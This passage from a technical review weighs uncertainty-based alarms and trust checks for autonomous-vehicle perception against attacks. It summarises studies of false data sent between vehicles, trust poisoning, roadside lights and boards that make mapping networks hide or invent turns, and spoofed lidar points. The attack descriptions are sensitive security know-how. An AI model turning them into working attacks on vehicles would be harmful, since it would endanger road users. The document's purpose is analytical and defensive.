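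SABER's detection rate fell to 48.7% against a weaker feature attack meant to remove an object. That attack hid the object in only 64% of cases, so some of the misses were harmless. More seriously, an attack of one or two frames may end before enough evidence builds up, and an attacker can spread the evidence across several objects by switching between them. The tests had only one attacker at a time, so they do not cover several vehicles sending false data that agrees.

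### False alarms with many senders

A receiver that checks more vehicles has more chances to accuse an honest one. If each of N honest senders has a false-alarm rate F and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

The table uses the rates measured before the attack in the tests with removed boxes, which are the closest to ordinary driving. It also uses a stricter, hypothetical rate.

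| Honest senders | F = 0.1% | F = 1.52% (SABER) | F = 22.81% (MATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 6% | 64% |
| 10 | 1% | 14% | 92% |
| 20 | 2% | 26% | 99% |

These probabilities are for a single check. With four senders and one check every three seconds, SABER's rate would produce about 73 false accusations an hour. A real system would keep its trust scores between checks, so many of these accusations might be against the same vehicle.

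If attackers are rare, few accusations would be correct. For example, if one vehicle in 10,000 is malicious and the system detects 90% of malicious vehicles, then at SABER's false-positive rate only about one accused vehicle in 170 would be an attacker.

Tao and colleagues limit false accusations with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. GCP gives each sender a p-value, which is low if few honest examples look as suspicious. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest position j for which

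p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ (j/m) · α

It then flags the senders up to that position. Suppose five honest senders have p-values of 0.03, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Separate tests at α = 5% would flag the sender with 0.03. The procedure compares 0.03 with 0.01, 0.2 with 0.02 and so on, and flags none of them.

If all the senders are honest, this limits the chance of any false accusation in a frame to 5%, however many senders there are. Tao and colleagues write that the limit holds for any dependence between the tests, but the standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. The limit also fails if fog makes every honest sender look unusual.

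The procedure makes a single attacker harder to catch in a large group. Among 20 senders, if the others look normal, the receiver flags the attacker only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, and it needs at least 399 calibration examples to produce a value that low. But a larger group also gives the receiver more senders to compare the attacker with, so the evidence against the attacker may be stronger.

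### What it costs to exclude an honest vehicle

On V2X-Sim, average precision without an attack was about 16 to 24 points higher when vehicles shared perception than when a car used only its own sensors. Excluding one vehicle out of five will usually lower average precision by much less, because the others see many of the same objects. But an average over whole scenes doesn't show the cases in which only one vehicle has the necessary view.

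For example, suppose a car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h, and a building hides a cyclist until the car is 15 metres away. Another vehicle can see the cyclist and reports it when the car is still 50 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react, it can stop with gentle braking of about 0.23 g. If it has excluded the sender, it has only 8 metres left after reacting. Even braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, it reaches the cyclist at about 35 km/h.

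A consistency check is especially likely to go wrong when only one vehicle can see the reported object, because no other vehicle can confirm the report. GCP and SABER reduce this risk by giving little weight to disagreement where the evidence is poor, but this also helps an attacker who reports a nonexistent cyclist behind a building. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER may be unable to decide between two vehicles with similar trust and conflicting reports. Better estimates of which areas each vehicle can see would help, but they would not supply a second observation of the hidden area.

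Attackers can also turn trust scores against honest vehicles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) shows that an attacker can do this without taking over a vehicle or sending a false message, by making the same thing look different to honest vehicles viewing it from different directions. The defence then treats the vehicle that disagrees with the rest as untrustworthy, even though it accurately reported what its sensor measured. In tests of four defences, including CAD and MATE, the attack caused a defence to flag or suppress the chosen honest vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Average precision fell by up to 6.0 points.

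More sensitive checks were better at catching subtly falsified data but also easier to misuse in this way. As a partial remedy, each vehicle can first run the check on its own perception and mark the places where the result is doubtful. The other vehicles leave those places out of its trust score. This reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100%, but a vehicle sending falsified data might benefit from the same exemption.

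A receiver can partly trust a vehicle it suspects. It could stop relying on that vehicle's claims that a road is clear, but still slow down a little when the vehicle reports a cyclist. In the junction example, easing off at 50 metres would delay the car by a few seconds if the report is false and might prevent a collision if it is true. An attacker could use this rule to slow traffic, so the response would have to stay mild until the car's own sensors or another vehicle confirms the report.

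## Online maps and estimates of the visible area

A road edge drawn in the wrong place can stay on a shared map and mislead cars that arrive much later, whereas a false report of a cyclist matters only until the car has passed the junction. Detailed road maps are traditionally labelled by hand, which is expensive, and they soon go out of date. Several companies therefore have cars predict lane lines, road edges and crossings from their own sensors as they drive, which researchers call online map construction.

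### A spread for every map point

A typical mapping network converts images from six cameras around the car into one grid of features seen from above. It uses this grid to draw each map element as a chain of points, often 20, and gives the element a class, such as "lane divider" or "road boundary", and a confidence score. The software then drops elements whose confidence is below a cut-off.

These networks originally gave no estimate of how far a point might be from its true position. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, added one to several of them. For each coordinate, the network predicts a position μ and a spread b. The training penalty for a true position v is

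L = ln(2b) + |v − μ| / b

The network learns to match b to its typical error, as it does with the predicted variance of a box, so b might be 0.8 metres for distant road edges and 0.1 metres for nearby ones.

In ordinary drives from the nuScenes dataset, the spread was large where parked cars or roadside objects blocked the cameras' view, and it generally grew with distance. Map elements in plain view had small spreads. A network that also uses earlier frames produced smaller spreads for places that had been in view a moment before. When Gu and colleagues passed the spread to software that predicts other vehicles' paths, the predictions improved by up to 15%.

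An alarm would have to allow for both distance and occlusion, because almost every street scene contains distant or partly hidden road edges, and a single threshold on b would constantly flag them. Comparing each point with clean points at a similar distance would help account for distance, but the software would need an estimate of the visible area to correct for occlusion.

The original method also treats the error at each point as independent of its neighbours. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticises this because roads are continuous. Suppose ten neighbouring points on a road edge all lie more than 2b to the left of where the network placed them. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is about two in a trillion. If the network has misplaced a bend, so that all ten points are wrong together, the chance is about 7%, the same as for one point. Software that assumes independence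 will therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty in a road's overall shape, and several attacks change that shape.

Later methods relax the assumption. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses a covariance for map points, so errors along and across the road can be correlated. *Uncertainty Matters* also links the errors at different points of the same element. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) estimates uncertainty about an element's class separately from uncertainty about its position, since a network can locate a line precisely even when it is unclear whether the line divides two lanes or marks the edge of the road.

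### Ten maps of the same scene

Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MapDiffusion*, measure uncertainty by drawing the map several times. Their network starts from random lines and adjusts them in five steps to fit the camera images. Different starting lines can lead to different maps. With ten maps of a scene, the software computes how much the score for each class varies at each location and adds up the variances:

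U = σ²(divider) + σ²(boundary) + σ²(crossing)

If five of the ten maps show a road boundary at some spot with a score of 1 and the other five show nothing there, U is 0.25. If all ten agree, U is 0, even if they are all wrong.

The average uncertainty was 0.0082 in areas the cameras could not see and 0.0063 in areas they could, a difference of 31%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak support for a threshold because, with averages this close, the values for individual scenes probably overlap a lot. Monninger and colleagues describe the values as qualitative indicators. They also point out that their network uses information from earlier frames, which reduces its uncertainty about places that have just gone out of view. They did not test any attacks.

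### Planning around uncertain road edges

A planner can use the spread to choose a path without raising an alarm. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds it to networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. The planner proposes several paths and rejects those that run too close to a road edge, requiring more distance where the edge's position is uncertain.

The rule measures closeness with a formula like the training penalty L, but uses a point on the path in place of the true position. In one dimension, a path 1 metre from a road edge scores 8.4 if b is 0.1 metres and 1.7 if b is 1 metre. If the rule rejects scores below 3, it accepts the path in the first case and rejects it in the second.

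| Planning network | Collisions, before → after | Leaving the drivable area, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.23% → 0.17% | 1.39% → 0.80% |
| SparseDrive | 0.10% → 0.07% | 1.06% → 0.88% |

The method achieves these improvements with only 1.9% more parameters. The improvements are averages over three seconds of planned driving, and not every figure improved. With VAD, the collision rate at one second rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. The results also come from ordinary recorded drives. If an attack moved a road edge by a metre and kept b small, the same rule could accept a path over the real kerb, because the path would seem to be a safe distance from a precisely known edge.

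### Forks drawn as straight roads

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that mapping networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical. At a fork, one edge of the road turns away while the other continues straight, and the network may draw both as straight. MapTR, a widely used mapping network, made this mistake in about a third of 100 asymmetric scenes without any attack. (The study gives the number as both 31 and 35.)

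A bright light or a printed board at the roadside made such errors more common. One kind of attack hid turns, and the share of scenes in which the planner could not reach one of its goals rose from 27% to 44%. Another made turns appear too early, and the share of scenes with a planned path across the real road edge rose from 10% to as much as 27%. The second attack lowered the accuracy score for road edges only from 48.9 to 46.2 out of 100, so a small average error in a map can still be dangerous.

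The attacks also worked on a real test vehicle, though less evenly. On closed roads, the light hid the turn in all eight scenes and the board hid it in seven. Early turns appeared in only three scenes with the light and two with the board. MapTR had already drawn one of the eight turns as straight without interference. In another test, a passing vehicle caused the same error by blocking the view.

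Lou and colleagues measured MapTR's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. It averaged 0.178 when MapTR wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetrical, and 0.464 when it drew a road as asymmetric. If individual scenes are close to these averages, a threshold of 0.3 would flag the forks that MapTR drew as forks and miss those it drew as straight roads.

Most of those alarms would be false. In a test on 100 symmetrical and 100 asymmetric scenes, MapTR drew 88 roads as asymmetric, and 69 of them were, by the lower of the two error counts. Flagging unusually low uncertainty would not help either, because low uncertainty is presumably normal on straight roads. The likely cause is the training data, in which only about a quarter of scenes are asymmetric. The network is less uncertain about the kind of road most common in its training data, and hiding a turn pushes its prediction towards that kind.

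The dropout measurements do not show what happens during an attack, because Lou and colleagues do not report attacking these scenes. Glare from a light could raise the uncertainty even if the resulting map looks familiar. They did not set a threshold or test uncertainty as a defence. They instead tested additional training on asymmetric roads, which reduced unreachable goals from 44% to 33% when the attacker used a light, but only to 41% with a printed board. Such training might also make uncertainty more informative by making forks more familiar, but they do not report dropout results for the retrained network.

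Adding lidar reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a different mapping network that combined cameras and lidar, attacking only the cameras still raised the share of unreachable goals from 15% to 27%.

### Changes that look like shadows or wet roads

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of recorded scenes in ways that resemble ordinary shadows, damp patches or worn surfaces, without changing the road layout. In 100 scenes, the average number of road edges that MapTR detected fell from 8.1 to 3.4. In a second test, meant to create false edges, the average rose from 9.0 to 10.9.

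The planner's route crossed a real road edge in 52% of scenes with missing edges. The planner stopped early or swerved in 33% of scenes with false edges. Two AI models classified 80% and 84% of the altered images as realistic, compared with 97% to 99% of the originals.

These attacks remove a road edge by lowering the network's confidence in it below the cut-off of 0.3, and create one by raising the network's confidence in an edge that does not exist. After a successful removal, the map contains no points for that edge and therefore no spread b to compare with a threshold. An alarm would need access to the discarded candidates, as with a missing stop sign. A false edge does have points, but its class confidence will tend to be high because the attack has optimised it. The spread of those points might still be unusually large, which would be worth testing.

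Wang and colleagues tested defences that filter images before the network processes them, but did not test an alarm based on uncertainty. The filters restored only 19% to 36% of the missing road edges, compared with 54% to 81% after an ordinary pixel attack. One filter removed about 78% of the false edges. The researchers suggest comparing camera maps with lidar, checking consistency over time, and checking whether shadows match the sun's position. These checks seem promising because they use information beyond a single image.

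False alarms would be a serious problem. MapTR missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples. An alarm that responded to every wrong map would therefore sound almost constantly, usually for small errors. Calibrating the alarm on many wet and shadowy roads would make it sound less often, but would also raise the threshold in the conditions that this attack imitates.

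### Two points instead of one

In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (August 2026) reported a stronger version of the attack on asymmetric roads. It uses up to two sources of near-infrared light, which people can barely see but some cameras record clearly. They tested it on MapTR and two other mapping networks, using the 100 scenes Lou and colleagues had used for their attacks.

| Result | No attack | One point | Two points |
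|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | 26–27% | 40–44% | 51–55% |
| Scenes with a path across the real road edge | 10–14% | 25–27% | 30–33% |

The ranges cover the three networks. The second point made a clear difference in attacks meant to hide a turn, and a smaller one in attacks meant to make it appear early. The attack also changed the map on a real vehicle, but that vehicle drove at no more than 10 km/h and its cameras had no infrared-blocking filter. Cars with such filters should be harder to fool.

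In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues measure neither confidence nor uncertainty and test no defence. The attack produces the same straight roads that MapTR was confident about in the dropout test, so an uncertainty threshold might not catch it.

### Estimating what a laser scanner can see

Checks between vehicles depend on knowing which areas each vehicle can see. If false laser points make a car's visible area appear to extend behind a lorry, other vehicles may wrongly flag the car for not reporting a cyclist there.

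*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested how uncertainty responds to this kind of attack. The system projects a laser scan onto an overhead grid and counts the points in each cell. A segmentation network then estimates the probability that the scanner can see each cell, and the system treats cells above a chosen probability, such as 0.7, as visible. Each cell's uncertainty is the standard deviation across Monte Carlo dropout runs.

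The tests used simulated drives, nuScenes recordings and scans from a small robot indoors, with up to 150 false points added to each scan. Precision was the share of the area estimated to be visible that really was visible. With 100 to 150 false points, it fell by 18% to 60% for older methods that fit a boundary around all the points.

A dropout network trained only on clean scans also estimated the visible area poorly under attack, but its uncertainty was much higher than on clean scans. This is more direct evidence for an uncertainty-based alarm than any of the map attacks provide, because the researchers compared the same network's uncertainty with and without an attack. A second network, trained on attacked scans, estimated the visible area well. On attacked scans from the simulator, its precision was 0.97, and it found 85% of the visible area.

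As with TUQCP, however, training on attacks could weaken the warning. A developer could run both networks, using the one trained on attacks to estimate the visible area and the one trained on clean scans to flag attacks.

Hallyburton and colleagues propose flagging every cell whose variance exceeds a threshold based on clean data. They report no threshold value, detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the rise in uncertainty is promising but not yet tested as an alarm. The number of cells also makes false alarms likely. Their finest grid has 512 by 512 cells, so a threshold that flagged just 0.1% of clean cells would mark about 262 cells in every scan. The software would need another rule for how many flagged cells, or what pattern of them, should trigger an alarm.

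The attack may also have been fairly easy to notice, because the false points in the uncertainty test were spread evenly around the scanner, which looks quite different from an ordinary scan. A compact group of points shaped like a car, or points chosen to keep the dropout runs in agreement, might cause less uncertainty. The researchers warn that adaptive attackers can get past simple filters, but they did not test their own uncertainty score against such attackers.

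A new environment could also cause false alarms. A network trained on the robot's clean indoor scans found 70% of the visible area in nuScenes, while one trained on nuScenes found 84%. Uncertainty may rise with such errors even when nobody has tampered with the scan.

### When a wrong map reaches other cars

Unlike the visible area, which changes from moment to moment, a map can outlast the conditions that produced it. *RTMap Real Time Recursive Mapping with Change Detection and Localization* (2025) describes a system in which cars upload the maps they construct and a cloud service combines them into a shared map for later trips. If an attacker hides a turn for an hour and the service accepts the resulting maps, the turn may still be missing from the shared map after the attacker has left. A later car with a clear view would then report a turn that the shared map lacks, and its accurate report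 could look suspicious.

Lou and colleagues warn that corrupted maps could mislead every user of a shared map. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and none of the three attack studies measures how many false elements would survive merging, how long they would last or how many cars they would reach.

Requiring several cars to agree gives little protection if they all make the same errors. Suppose each car has a 31% chance of missing a particular fork, and the service accepts whatever most of 11 cars report. If the cars' errors were independent, the shared map would be wrong about 9% of the time. If all the cars ran the same network and misread the same forks, it would still be wrong 31% of the time. A roadside attack creates shared errors because it can affect every car that passes within view. Uncertainty would not reveal the problem if all the cars were confident in the same wrong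 map.

Weighting reports by their stated certainty could make the problem worse, because the service might give more weight to the straight roads that MapTR drew incorrectly but with confidence.

A strict threshold can also delay correct map updates. Roadworks can contradict the usual lane layout, and Monninger and colleagues list them among the causes of ambiguity in mapping, so accurate reports of roadworks are likely to have high uncertainty. Suppose ten participating cars an hour pass a newly closed lane, and the service needs three accepted reports before it changes the map. If it accepts every report, the change takes about 18 minutes. If it rejects 80% of the reports because the scene is unfamiliar, the change takes about 90 minutes, while other cars approach the closed lane with an outdated map.

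When cars share a map, missed attacks and false alarms both do more harm. If 1,000 cars use a section of the map before anyone corrects it, all of them may receive a false road edge that the alarm missed, or lack a warning about roadworks that it wrongly rejected. Because sharing makes both mistakes worse, the larger number of cars is not in itself a reason for a stricter threshold.

A map service can often wait before acting on an uncertain report, unlike a car that has to decide whether to brake. It could keep the report, mark that stretch of road as doubtful, and instruct approaching cars to rely more on their own sensors. Meanwhile, it could run slower checks on the original images or request reports from cars with different cameras or mapping networks. Agreement among these different cars would be better evidence than repeated reports from identical cars, although an attack that transfers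 between networks could still fool several of them.
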